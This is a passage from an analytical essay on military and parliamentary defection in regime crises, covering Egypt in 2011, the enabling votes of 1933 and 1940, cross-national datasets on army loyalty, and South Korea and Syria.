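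The soldiers reacted very differently. At first many tried to push people off their vehicles, and one officer hit a climber with his signal flag. On 2 February, when Mubarak's supporters attacked the square, Captain Maged Boules fired into the air to hold them back and wept as protesters embraced him. At another entrance, soldiers refused to intervene and said their duty was only to secure the area. Boules and these soldiers served in the same army and had been near the same crowd for days. The chants may have moved some soldiers more than others, or the units may have had different orders.

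On 9 March, after Mubarak had fallen, protesters tried the chant again on soldiers who had come to clear the square. This time the soldiers followed orders, and gangs of thugs beat the protesters. Ketchley points out that military police kept the column in tight formation and moving at a run, which fits his view that fraternisation depends on physical closeness. But the generals were now governing the country themselves, and the protesters faced overwhelming odds. The chant was evidently not enough on its own, though we can't tell which of the missing conditions mattered most.

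### From the soldiers to the generals

Ketchley could not trace soldiers who had served in the square, so his evidence about their feelings comes almost entirely from footage and protesters' memories. A soldier who smiles for a photograph may sympathise with the uprising or may just be trying to avoid trouble.

The generals are even harder to understand. Bou Nassif says that fear of mutiny held them back, and fraternisation could have contributed to that fear. Any commander considering an attack would have had to ask whether soldiers who had spent days being hugged and photographed would obey. Ketchley suggests this possibility but says that we can only speculate. Some evidence supports it. The army sent military police into the square to strengthen discipline. Bennani-Chraïbi also reports that the command repeatedly surveyed its troops on their willingness to fire, so the generals apparently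 didn't think they could infer this from the soldiers' pay.

However, it is still unclear whether anyone ordered the army to attack. The generals' ruling council said it had refused an order to fire on the protesters, but later retracted the claim. The generals could also have held back without believing the chant themselves. If they did so because their soldiers might have believed it, the frame influenced them only by changing what they expected of other people. The Egyptian evidence is therefore much stronger for framing's effect on soldiers than for its direct effect on elites.

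### Did the frame work only on people with little to lose?

According to MERIP, junior and middle-ranking Egyptian officers earned between $333 and $414 a month, about as much as a Cairo taxi driver. Many could not afford a flat and so could not marry. The luckiest retired generals sat on the boards of state companies and could expect at least $16,670 a month. A structuralist can therefore argue that the protesters succeeded, to the extent they did, because the men they were talking to had little reason to defend Mubarak. The generals seem to have drawn a similar conclusion after he fell, since they sped up promotions for junior officers and gave them extra pay during protests in Tahrir Square.

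This is a good objection, but low pay can make an officer dissatisfied without determining what he does about it. He might join the protesters, go home, or obey in the hope of a bonus. Bou Nassif's own comparison with Syria also leaves room for framing. Syrian soldiers did not necessarily gain from Asad's rule either, he says, but Asad's fellow Alawis "can be convinced" that they are fighting for the survival of their community. Mubarak could not have made a similar appeal, because no ethnic or religious divide separated his army from the protesters. In this explanation, the sectarian divide made the frame plausible, but somebody still had to persuade the soldiers to accept it.

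The objection is probably right that frames seldom win over people whose interests all strongly favor the other side. This limit matters less for a ruler's security, because the people with the least at stake are often the armed soldiers. But it matters a lot for elites, because a general with a fortune to protect has a much stronger reason than his lieutenants to reject an account of events that would require him to give it up.

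### Cause or excuse?

People also adopt frames afterwards to justify what they have done. Ketchley, in *Egypt in a Time of Revolution* (2017), notes that within weeks of Captain Boules's stand, large posters of the scene had appeared outside military bases and checkpoints. On the first anniversary of the uprising, armoured vehicles drove through Cairo with the protesters' chant on their sides. By then soldiers had killed peaceful protesters in other demonstrations. The slogan would have helped the generals justify their rule whatever their reasons for not shooting in February 2011, so the posters are not evidence of those reasons.

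This problem affects most research on ideas. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, warns that ideas are unusually hard to measure and tend to occur alongside other plausible causes. Parsons (1999), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, thinks interpreting what people meant will never persuade sceptics, but researchers can often measure the effect of ideas in other ways. In the 2002 published version, he concludes that only leadership based on certain ideas explains why western Europeans created the European Economic Community rather than weaker institutions.

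The best evidence that framing affects defection would come from officers who had the same rank, pay, background and information about who was winning, but who heard different descriptions of what they were doing. If chance decided which description each officer heard, perhaps because of where their units happened to park, and they then behaved differently, the framing probably contributed. Xu and Wang Fuyi, the political commissar of Xu's group army, are a weak version of this comparison. They received the same order on the same afternoon, and only Xu refused. But Wang was a political officer, so his training and stakes may both have been different, and he received the order from Xu, who told Wang that he disagreed with it.

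The timing of statements can also help in judging motives. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates Xu's court martial to 17 March 1990, but much of the evidence concerned what he had said the previous May, before anyone knew how the crackdown would end. That evidence came from the superiors he had defied, who had no reason to make his motives look noble. They may have had reason to make him look disloyal, and Xu admitted the remark about history but denied another they attributed to him, that the Party was the wrong body to issue the order.

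Xu could still have disliked the order first and thought of a principle soon afterwards. One test is whether the principle limited what he was prepared to do. He suggested stationing the army in the suburbs, which fits his view that the protests were a political problem and would be an odd proposal from someone who only wanted to avoid the work. An excuse is usually easier to change than a principle. The Egyptian generals, for instance, later withdrew their claim that they had refused an order to shoot.

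A frame can be both an excuse for defecting and a cause of it. An officer may have wanted to stay in barracks all along, but do so only when he can tell his colleagues, and perhaps a court, that he was protecting the people. The frame lowers his threshold for defecting by making it less risky, without changing what he wants. To detect this, we would need to know what officers wanted before the frame became available. The Egyptian army's surveys of its own troops might help if it ever released them, because the soldiers answered before they knew who would win.

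## Two parliaments that voted away their power, 1933 and 1940

Soldiers rarely record why they held their fire, but members of parliament leave minutes, letters, diaries and published lists of votes. Historians therefore have a better chance of finding out what legislators believed before they knew the outcome. In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff used such records to explain why most members of the German parliament in 1933, and of the French parliament in 1940, voted to hand their powers to someone who meant to rule without them.

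These votes are hard to reconcile with a simple structural explanation. A seat in parliament is worth little once parliament has no power, so anyone who inferred the members' interests from their offices would have expected them to refuse. Howard Kimeldorf's comment on the book, *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010), stresses the puzzle of powerful people acting against their own interests. But the members also had jobs, families and lives to protect, which may have given them reasons to consent.

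*Non-action in times of catastrophe*, an essay on Ermakoff's book, summarises his description of the choice as a game. A challenger wants more power than the constitution allows, and other parties can block him. If they all refuse, he must either accept the existing order or try to seize power illegally, so refusing does not guarantee that democracy survives. If they consent, he gets unlimited power legally.

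### Berlin, 23 March 1933

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition. Nazi activists attacked and threatened their opponents before and after the election of 5 March, but the coalition still fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution. On 21 March Hitler submitted the enabling bill, which would let him make laws and alter the constitution for four years.

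Parliament met two days later in the Kroll Opera House, because a fire had destroyed its own chamber in February. Outside, a crowd of Nazis demanded full powers and threatened trouble if they did not get them. The Communist deputies were in jail or in hiding. The bill passed with 444 votes, including those of the Catholic Centre Party, the Bavarian People's Party and the German State Party, all of which had previously upheld the republic. The only votes against it came from the 94 Social Democrats present.

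Two thirds of the 538 votes was 359, so the bill passed with 85 votes to spare. No deputy could have stopped it by changing only his or her own vote.

### Vichy, 10 July 1940

The French vote followed a military collapse. Germany attacked on 10 May and defeated France in six weeks. On 16 June the prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned. President Albert Lebrun replaced him with Marshal Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, who signed an armistice on 22 June. Pétain's deputy, Pierre Laval, saw the defeat as a chance to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime aligned with Germany and Italy.

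Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2019), in *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties*, describe how hard it was to organise opposition before the 1940 vote. The government summoned parliament to Vichy on the night of 4 July, when members were scattered across the country. Fewer than 300 had arrived by 8 July, and they received the bill only on the 9th. Its single paragraph gave the government full powers under Pétain's authority, including the power to issue a new constitution. Kimeldorf writes that both parliaments decided after long and public deliberation, but this seems a poor description of Vichy.

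Of the 847 members of France's two chambers, 669 took part in the 1940 vote, with 569 in favour, 80 against and 20 abstaining. Defeat by Germany had not made this outcome inevitable. France could have appointed a caretaker government, as Belgium and the Netherlands did, and Hitler mainly wanted the country to stay stable. Most members also did not favour dictatorship in principle. The 1936 election, which chose the lower chamber, had brought a left-wing coalition to power.

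### Did threats produce the votes?

In *Abdication and political collapse*, a 2018 essay in Politika, Ermakoff argues against the most obvious explanation of the German vote, coercion, because the Social Democrats were in more danger from the Nazis than the Centre Party was and still voted no. He thinks the Social Democrats still had something to lose. The Nazis would not negotiate over the fate of people they identified as Jews, but other Social Democrats might have hoped for some accommodation, and some of them considered abstaining to keep that possibility open.

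The Social Democrats' vote against the Enabling Act shows that threats don't automatically produce consent, but it is weaker evidence about why the Centre Party consented. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if they think compliance will spare them. Centre Party deputies may have hoped that a yes vote would bring some safety for themselves or their party, while most Social Democrats expected persecution either way. Ermakoff partly allows for this, arguing that the effect of pressure depends on how people interpret it, so two groups can respond differently to similar threats.

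In France, General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, declared after a military parade near Vichy that the country must be cleansed of the people who had brought it to this point. Rumours of a coup spread, and on the day of the vote military police surrounded the casino where parliament met. Members knew their individual votes would become public. They could also see that the Nazis had driven Otto Wels, the only German deputy to speak against Hitler's bill, into exile and stripped him of his citizenship.

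In *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment* (2010), Ari Adut assesses the book and draws attention to this fear of retaliation in 1940 and to opportunism. Ermakoff accepts in his reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), that a theory of decisions has to deal with people's motives. His later essay also allows for opportunism. He says that some members of a threatened group change sides because they think they will probably benefit.

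Statistical evidence from Vichy gives Adut some support. Lacroix and colleagues found that members who were civil servants by profession were less likely to vote no, perhaps because they feared losing their jobs. Freemasons, whom Pétain's supporters were already attacking, were more likely to vote no. We would expect this pattern if threats worked mainly on people who could avoid harm by complying.

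### Did the members know what they were voting for?

After the war, Oskar Farny, a Centre Party deputy in 1933, wrote on his denazification questionnaire that nobody had known which direction Hitler would take. He said Hitler's statement to parliament had been moderate and full of reassurances.

Ermakoff has good evidence against this. Hitler had told a court in 1930 that his party would use legal means to gain power, and the Nazis had never hidden their contempt for democracy. On 12 February 1933 Eugen Bolz, a Centre Party deputy and the prime minister of Württemberg, warned that the Nazis believed the state could do anything and the individual meant nothing. Ludwig Kaas, the Centre's chairman, mentioned the danger of a Nazi dictatorship in the party bulletin that month.

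Politicians exaggerate during election campaigns, so the Centre Party's internal documents are more telling. In early March 1933, a strictly confidential memo for party officials discussed what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and rumours that the Centre Party would be next. In France in 1940, Laval told members of parliament at information meetings that he wanted to align the country with totalitarian states, and newspapers described the bill as a revolution.

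A deputy who knew that Hitler wanted a dictatorship could still have wrongly believed that a concession would restrain him or that refusal would change nothing. Ermakoff's evidence about the Nazis' aims does not rule this out. But he thinks such beliefs tend to follow the decision, because people who have acquiesced look for information that makes their choice seem reasonable. If so, Hitler's reassurances did little to persuade deputies like Farny and mainly gave them a justification afterwards. To find out, we would need to know which deputies said they trusted the reassurances before they knew how their party would vote.

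### Did they secretly agree?

Some historians argue that the Centre Party gave in because it had never been fully committed to parliamentary democracy, and that its hierarchical ideas about society made an understanding with the Nazis attractive. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto made a stronger and more general claim, that a ruling group gives up without a fight when it stops believing in itself or adopts its opponents' slogans.

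The Centre Party's deputies did not sound like sympathisers when they met on the day of the vote. In the morning Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill the most monstrous thing anyone had ever asked of a parliament. In the afternoon Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth spoke against it. Four days later another deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote to Brüning that the decision had been one of the hardest of his life. At Vichy, some members who had voted yes left the chamber in tears.

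Distress is good evidence that a member was not enthusiastic, but he may have been torn because he partly agreed. Lacroix and colleagues found that left-wing and centrist members of the French parliament were more likely than right-wing ones to oppose the bill. Yet 85% of those taking part voted for it, and only 18 members had signed a declaration calling for a "new authoritarian order". Sympathy probably explains some of the yes votes but not most of them.

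### Collective alignment

Ermakoff concludes that none of these explanations is sufficient. He starts instead from the members' uncertainty. Many did not know what to do, and they knew that their colleagues didn't either. They therefore tried to align with one another, by which he means making themselves indistinguishable from those they regarded as peers.

Before the vote, Kaas told the Centre Party's deputies that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone and that "the vote needs to be depersonalized". A deputy may want others to vote with him even when the result is certain, because a shared decision is easier to defend later and exposes him less to reprisals. By contrast, an officer with a defection threshold waits for colleagues to defect because each defection makes the ruler's fall more likely.

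According to Ermakoff, people can align in three ways. In sequential alignment, a few commit publicly, others follow, and their example brings in still more. In alignment through local knowledge, people ask the colleagues around them what they intend to do and guess from the answers what the whole group will do. In tacit alignment, people don't communicate, but each considers how an event everybody knows about will affect the others.

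At Vichy the members voted simultaneously, so they had to judge how colleagues would vote from earlier statements and public events. On 9 July, parliament had voted on the principle of changing the constitution, and only four members had opposed it. That vote might easily have convinced doubters that resistance was hopeless. But some members were organising openly. Twenty-seven signed a declaration against dismantling the republic, and 38 senators backed a motion to let Pétain draft a constitution under parliamentary supervision. In the end, 80 members voted against the bill.

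The Centre Party's doubters could meet, hear their chairman and settle on a common vote, and the party supported the bill despite the objections raised that afternoon. In France, the parties had largely collapsed. Senator Jean-Marie Froget wrote to his daughter on 9 July that there were no parties any more. This contrast fits Ermakoff's theory, since a group that can settle on a common position should hide more of its private disagreement. But it is only suggestive, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

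### How one person can affect the rest

Ermakoff's 2015 article *The Structure of Contingency* developed these ideas into a theory of when a situation is open, meaning that several futures are possible at once. In Bennani-Chraïbi's summary, a situation is open when people's choices depend on one another, they recognise that everyone is uncertain, and they have no established script to follow. In principle, a researcher could find evidence of this in what people said and did before the outcome, such as hesitating or repeatedly asking colleagues what they would do.

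One of his cases is the night of 4 August 1789, when the French National Assembly abolished feudal privileges. The members had met to discuss a decree to restore order during peasant revolts. A nobleman, the vicomte de Noailles, proposed abolishing feudal rights, and the duc d'Aiguillon supported him. Three commoners then attacked feudal abuses, which angered many nobles. After an attempt to return the debate to the decree, the duc de Châtelet announced that he approved of the proposals and was giving up all feudal rights on his estates. Other nobles immediately did the same, clergy renounced their tithes, and towns and provinces surrendered their privileges. By about 2:30 a.m., the legal basis of the old social order was gone.

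Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, thought that collective emotion had carried the members beyond their selfish interests. Ermakoff replies that the joy came after Châtelet's statement. Before it, the nobles had hesitated, and the meeting could have turned into another quarrel. The sequence supports Ermakoff but does not show that Châtelet was indispensable. Two other nobles had already spoken for reform, and if Châtelet had stayed silent, someone else might have made a similar offer a few minutes later.

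Ermakoff distinguishes four ways in which one person's act can have collective effects in such a situation:

- **Pyramidal:** the person is at the top of a hierarchy, so subordinates carry out the decision. When General Ali Mohsen joined the opposition in Yemen, his division went with him.
- **Pivotal:** the act decisively shifts the balance of power. The refusal of Brazil's army commander in 2022 was probably pivotal, if Bolsonaro's plan could not go ahead without the army.
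- **Sequential:** others see what the person has done and align with it, as the nobles did after Châtelet spoke.
- **Epistemic:** the act changes what people believe they all believe. King Juan Carlos's broadcast in 1981 probably had this effect.

One act can work in several of these ways. Kaas's influence depended on what other deputies did after hearing him and on what they now expected of one another. He could not order them to vote yes, and his own vote was one of 444 yes votes.

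Ermakoff also argues that trivial accidents come to matter to a whole group through their effect on particular individuals. General Xu's kidney stone, for example, could have mattered only because he commanded thousands of soldiers.

### Did family background predict the French votes?

If the members at Vichy were uncertain and watching one another, we might expect their backgrounds to be weak predictors of how they voted. Lacroix and colleagues tested one kind of background, membership in a "democratic dynasty", which they defined as a political family whose founder had opposed an earlier autocratic regime or supported one of the French republics.

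They matched biographies of all 847 members from a parliamentary dictionary with the votes in the official journal. Of these members, 126 had a relative who had held political office before them, and 66 of those 126 belonged to democratic dynasties. The differences were large among the members who took part in the vote.

| Family background | Voted against the bill |
|---|---|
| Democratic dynasty | 21.1% |
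| No political dynasty | 11.4% |
| Other political dynasty | 7.8% |

Members of democratic dynasties also had more education, and more of them had worked in law. To account for such differences, the economists used a logit model, which estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of an outcome while holding the others constant. The controls included age, profession, political orientation, military service and whether Germany occupied the member's area. Belonging to a democratic dynasty raised the probability of voting no by 7.6 to 9.0 percentage points.

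The result held up when they accounted for members who never reached Vichy, and when they treated abstention as a middle position between yes and no. They also compared members of democratic dynasties with others who had similar recorded characteristics, and found a difference of 8.8 to 12.7 points.

They suggest that the effect may be causal. This is plausible, but matching can only account for recorded characteristics, and a family's temperament or local standing might have affected both its politics and its members' votes. The numbers are also small. There were only 66 members of democratic dynasties, so the 21.1% who voted no were at most 13 people.

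Lacroix and colleagues give three reasons why family might matter. These politicians had inherited an electoral advantage that would be useless in a dictatorship, they had grown up with democratic values, and their relatives might have held them to those values. The first is a material interest of the kind structuralists emphasise, but Lacroix and colleagues think inherited values and beliefs are a more likely explanation. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that prior conditions affected the vote than to the narrower claim that material stakes did. Even in this group, only slightly more than one in five of those taking part voted no.

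Some other results bear on alignment. A member was more likely to oppose the bill if others from his département, or local administrative area, opposed it. They may have influenced one another, but shared local conditions could also explain the pattern. The votes of other members of his party made no significant difference, which fits the view that the parties had fallen apart. Members whom the whole chamber had often applauded were more likely to vote no, but evidently too few of their admirers followed them to defeat the bill.

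### Why did they align towards surrender?

Alignment can explain why uncertain people vote together, but they could also have united in opposition. The Social Democrats were just as united as the Centre Party. John R. Hall names this difficulty in the title of his critique, *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010). In his reply, Ermakoff acknowledges that the comments raise questions about how much his theory explains and how indeterminate the process is.

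His Politika essay suggests part of an answer. A few people act regardless of what the others do, either because they want to join the winning side or because they could not live with anything except resistance. Most of the rest wait for a signal. The group's direction then depends on who commits first and whom the others are prepared to follow. Prior conditions can affect both, since a party's history influences how many of its members will resist alone and whom they choose as leader. But two parties with similar members might still make different choices if a different person spoke first in each.

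Ermakoff interprets Kaas's remark to the Centre Party deputies as meaning that they should vote together, whichever way they voted. But according to Clara Siebert's diary, the German source in Ermakoff's footnote, Kaas said that only a united vote could make *accepting* the bill impersonal. If the diary is accurate, he told frightened deputies how to share the responsibility for a yes vote. The Social Democrats' unanimous no shows that a party could also share the responsibility for refusing.

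## What comparisons across and within countries show

If conditions before a crisis largely determine what an army does, someone who knows those conditions should predict its behaviour correctly much more often than someone who doesn't. We can't test this with a single case, such as the vote at Vichy or the afternoon in Tunis. We need many crises, including those in which the army did what everyone expected.

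*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers 40 cases of the "dictator's endgame" between 1946 and 2014. In these crises, a mostly peaceful movement demands that the ruler go, the police fail to contain it, and the ruler needs the army. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15 by staying in barracks or openly backing the opposition, and staged a coup in six.

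Someone who knew nothing about these countries and always guessed repression would be right in 19 of 40 cases. If the question is only whether the army defected, with coups counted as defection, the best guess is that it did, which would be right in 21 cases. A structural explanation has to be right more often than these guesses.

### How the 40 cases were chosen

The dataset leaves out many protests, which limits what it can show. Croissant and colleagues began with a database of resistance campaigns, extended it to 2014 using media sources and expert interviews, and found 79 largely nonviolent campaigns that aimed to change an authoritarian regime or its leader. They then dropped every campaign that had not faced at least medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a dictator calls in the army only after the police have failed.

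This is sensible, but the dataset leaves out rulers whose forces frighten people out of protesting. In *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, Chin, Song and Wright (2022) report that nearly 60% of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Such campaigns were rarer where the ruler had more personal control of the security forces. A one-standard-deviation increase in that control lowered the yearly chance of a campaign, which averaged 3.8%, by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. If the armies least likely to defect are also the least likely to face a campaign, the 40 cases understate how much structure matters.

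The coding of outcomes is debatable too. Croissant and colleagues treat each military as one body and record its initial reaction. They list Tunisia in 2011 as a loyalty shift, although Wolf found that the army stayed loyal until Ben Ali had gone. They list Egypt in 2011 as a coup, whereas Dworschak cites it as a prime example of an army siding with protesters. They list Mali in 1991 as repression, but Neu (2021) describes it as a coup. With only 40 cases, recoding a few could change the percentages noticeably.

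### How well the conditions predict repression

The table shows how often armies repressed protests with and without each condition. The last column is calculated from the totals that Croissant and colleagues report.

| Condition | Repression where present | Repression where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Army stacked with loyalists | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
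| Army with a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Rival security force | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Socially diverse protest movement | 15 of 34 (44%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Guessing repression in military regimes and defection everywhere else would be right in 27 of 40 cases, compared with 21 for the blind guess. The same kind of rule gets 26 right using stacking and 24 using past abuses. These are real improvements, but even the best rule is wrong about a third of the time. The scores also overstate how well the rules would predict new cases, because the rules were chosen with the outcomes already known.

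The result for military regimes fits poorly with Geddes's theory that professional officers have less reason than party officials to hold on to power. The two could both be true if officers hand over power when they quarrel among themselves but resist when a crowd demands it. Still, a structuralist relying only on her theory might well have predicted the wrong result.

Past abuses should matter because officers who have tortured or killed people may fear prosecution under the next government. Nine of the 15 armies without a record of such abuses shifted their loyalty, compared with six of the 25 that had one. The armies with bad records also staged five of the six coups, which makes sense because a coup lets officers abandon the ruler without putting themselves at his opponents' mercy. But there are exceptions in both directions. Argentina's armed forces had waged a "dirty war" against their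 own society and still withdrew in 1982, after losing the Falklands War. China's army had no history of large-scale abuses before it killed protesters in 1989.

In 12 of the 19 cases of repression, the ruler lost office within a year despite the shooting. This doesn't necessarily mean that the officers backed the wrong side. After the Polish army suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, for example, the party leadership replaced Władysław Gomułka but kept the regime. When officers estimate the chance that the ruler will fall, they care about whether the people who can protect or punish them will fall too.

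Croissant and colleagues conclude that no single factor predicts perfectly, but that someone who knows enough about all of them in a given country can make "a highly educated guess". They do not test such guesses on new cases. Learning how the factors combine from only 40 crises would also be hard, because five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations.

### Coup-proofing and nonviolence in larger samples

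Dworschak analysed 928 campaign-years from 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. He wanted to distinguish governments that divide their forces to prevent coups from those that do so to specialise. India, for example, has a low risk of a coup but has many separate forces because it faces both Pakistan and several insurgencies. His index rises with the number of forces and with how unequal they are in size, and he lets its effect vary with the country's coup risk.

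For a country near the bottom of the scale for coup risk and typical in other respects, moving from an undivided force to a moderately specialised one cut the predicted chance of defection from 76% to 14%. With coup risk also at its median, Dworschak's coefficients imply a smaller fall, from roughly 42% to 16%. The data don't record whether defection occurred in 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so the model has to estimate those outcomes. Defection occurred in 22% of the rest. Always guessing that nobody would defect would therefore be right 78% of the time, which is hard for any model to beat.

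Studies of coup-proofing seem to reach different conclusions about whether it works. Chin and colleagues studied 181 protest episodes and found that personalised security forces increased repression relative to the three years before the protests. The effect was largest in a campaign's first year and was close to zero by the fifth. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found defection more likely where rulers had used a broad set of coup-proofing measures. Neu analysed civil resistance campaigns from 1950 to 2011 and found that rulers who took personal control of the security forces were more likely to face defection, while those who shifted power from the army to a civilian party were more likely to face a coup.

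These findings are compatible if different units respond differently. If a ruler favours his presidential guard over the army, the guard may shoot more and the army may defect more. Chin and colleagues expect personalised forces to split in this way, and they measure how much the state repressed, not how many officers obeyed. For a general deciding what to do, knowing which force controls the road to the palace may be much more useful than knowing the military's average loyalty.

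Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, said that nonviolent tactics were much more likely to lead to defection than violent ones. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that this depends on the kind of disloyalty. Nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, but desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns.

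Protesters decide during the crisis whether to stay nonviolent, and they can change tactics. If their restraint makes soldiers more likely to hold back, soldiers' behaviour can follow a regular pattern and still depend on what other people decide during the crisis. But part of the relationship may run the other way, because protesters may find it easier to stay peaceful when they already expect soldiers not to shoot.

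### Why a significant result can leave a case open

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The pattern across many cases can be clear even when individual cases are hard to predict. If there were 4,000 crises with the same proportions as the 40 above, we could be almost certain that stacked armies repress more often, although 35% of them would still defect. With more data we could be surer of the 35%, but a ruler still wouldn't know whether his own army would defect.

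The cases that a model gets wrong were not necessarily contingent, since unrecorded conditions or coding errors may explain them. Getting a case right also doesn't show that interests determined the outcome. Stacking may keep an army loyal partly because each officer expects the others to stay, and news that some had left could still change their minds.

A better test of a predictive model is to try it on crises its makers did not use to build it. Forecasters have done this for the outbreak of uprisings, with limited success for unarmed ones, but whether the army then defects is a separate question. Crises since 2014 could test the educated guess that Croissant and colleagues propose, if someone applied it before looking at the outcomes. The cases would also have to include rulers who survived. Harkness, in *Policy Roundtable*, introduces studies of Algeria, Sudan, Gambia and Zimbabwe, but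 a long-standing ruler fell in all four, so they can't show how often similar armies stay loyal.

### South Korea in 1980 and 1987

Comparing one country at two moments holds much of its history and institutions constant. In May 1980, General Chun Doo-hwan sent paratroopers against protesters in Kwangju, South Korea, and hundreds of people died. In June 1987, facing nationwide demonstrations, he ordered the army to prepare for martial law but then accepted free presidential elections. His faction of officers, the Hana group, was powerful in both years.

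The conditions had looked favourable to democracy even before the first crackdown. As *If At First You Don't Succeed* describes, South Korea in October 1979 had a faltering economy, a wave of strikes, student protests, an active opposition and an American government that resented the dictator, Park Chung-hee. His regime was split between hard-liners and soft-liners. Park's intelligence chief assassinated him, and a provisional government promised elections. Six months later Chun had consolidated power by force. Someone judging by these conditions might have predicted a transition in 1979, eight years before it happened.

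Kim (2013), in *Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea*, argues that the army itself had changed by 1987. He analysed the careers of 2,666 graduates of the Korea Military Academy and found that promotions favoured the Hana group. Officers outside it increasingly resented their Hana superiors, and some came to see democracy as a way to replace them. Academy graduates had helped Chun's mutiny in December 1979 partly out of similar anger at an older generation of generals who had held back their promotions.

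This explanation is structural, but the structure it describes changes. It concerns promotions more than pay or troop numbers, and the resentment built up before the 1987 protests began. But resentful officers might still have obeyed. Chun never gave the final order, so we don't know how many units would have refused. *Democratization in South Korea during 1979-1987*, a thesis, however, finds no significant division within the regime. To settle this, we would need records of what commanders told Chun in June 1987 and what he believed about their troops.

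Other things had also changed between 1980 and 1987. The protests of 1980 centred on students, illegal unions and the people of one disfavoured region, while those of 1987 reached every region and included the urban middle classes. The United States pressed the regime not to use force. Chun had also promised to leave at the end of his term, so an officer who fired on crowds in 1987 would have been defending a president who was already due to leave. The regime also had a chance of winning the election it accepted. The opposition split its vote between two candidates, and Chun's colleague Roh Tae-woo won.

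Bae, in *External Threats and Democratization from Military Rule*, offers another reason why the officers could risk giving way. An army that faces a lasting foreign threat can expect to keep its influence under a civilian government, because the country will still need it. Bae uses this to explain why South Korea's transition succeeded while Burma's army crushed the 1988 movement. But North Korea was also a threat in 1980, so the threat alone can't explain why Chun's regime behaved differently seven years later.

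### Syria in 2011 and December 2024

The core of the Syrian army's officer corps stayed with Bashar al-Assad in 2011, which at first looks like the best case for stacking. Chin and colleagues cite research on middle-ranking officers whose housing, sectarian ties and isolation from the rest of society left them few prospects outside the army.

On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive in north-west Syria. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. Much of his army retreated or deserted with little fighting. The regime still favoured Alawi officers, so that favouritism alone can't explain both outcomes.

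Other material conditions had become much worse. Inflation had reduced ordinary soldiers' pay to a few tens of dollars a month, and years of war and emigration had left the army short of men. Russia, whose air force had helped rescue Assad starting in 2015, was fighting in Ukraine. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him on the ground. Twenty years earlier, Bellin had named lost revenue and lost foreign support as reasons for a security force to give way, so her theory fits 2024 well.

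Yet low pay and a shortage of men had troubled the army for years without causing it to collapse, so they explain why it was vulnerable better than why it fell apart in less than two weeks. After Aleppo fell, every officer could see that the front would not hold and that the allies were not coming in strength, and he knew that the others could see it too. Foreign backing therefore supports both sides of the argument, because it supplies aircraft and soldiers and also gives officers a reason to believe that the ruler will survive.

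On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers. The threshold formula may explain why this did so little. Soldiers would benefit from the higher pay only if Assad survived, and an officer who thinks the ruler has a 95% chance of falling will stay only if his loss from defecting if the ruler survives is more than 19 times his gain if the ruler falls.

The rebels also promised safety to soldiers who surrendered and offered reassurances to minorities. These messages may have persuaded some officers, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the rebels' victories. Alawis had good reason to doubt the messages. In March 2025, fighters aligned with the new government killed hundreds of Alawi civilians on the coast.

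The two Syrian crises also differ in that the regime initially asked soldiers to shoot unarmed protesters in 2011, but asked them to fight an advancing army in 2024. The widespread desertion in 2024 is what Dahl and colleagues would expect in a violent campaign, but it is weaker evidence about whether Assad's generals could have been persuaded to change sides.

### When beliefs change faster than stakes

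Some crises move so quickly that pay and recruitment have no time to change. In Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh accepted his election defeat and then annulled the results. According to Harkness, his security forces stayed loyal until a regional force, part of a deployment of 7,000 troops, reached the border. The army's high command then announced that it would not fight, and Jammeh resigned. His officers now expected him to lose because of the foreign troops; they had presumably not become more committed to democracy that week. A message alone could have created the same expectation only if they had believed a bluff.

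South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 lasted only hours. It was an attempted seizure of power, so it isn't directly comparable with the protests of 1980 and 1987, but those years may have affected what the officers thought they risked. Kim recounts that in the 1990s a civilian president had Chun, Roh and other generals prosecuted for the 1979 mutiny and the Kwangju killings, and that their sentences ranged from three years to life. An officer in 2024 knew that even a successful coup might lead to prison years later. That knowledge did not stop commanders from deploying their troops, but it may have made them more cautious about what the troops did next.

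Madagascar in 2025 shows how the same history can support opposite predictions. Protests over water and power cuts began in September. On 11 October CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, sided with the protesters. Rajoelina fled, and on 14 October the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. CAPSAT's role in 2009 gave observers reason to watch it, but could have suggested either that it would protect the president it had helped install or that it was willing to remove one. The crisis would also be hard to classify in the 40-case dataset, because it began as a loyalty shift and became a coup within days.

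### How hindsight affects the evidence

Bennani-Chraïbi argues that the Arab uprisings surprised scholars, who then explained the results as though they had been inevitable. She criticises statistical studies that trace the differences between countries to conditions such as regime type and ethnic divisions, because such conditions capture only what existed before the uprisings. She also objects that scholars who allow for contingency usually find it among the protesters, and treat the regime as a wall against which the protesters hit tennis balls.

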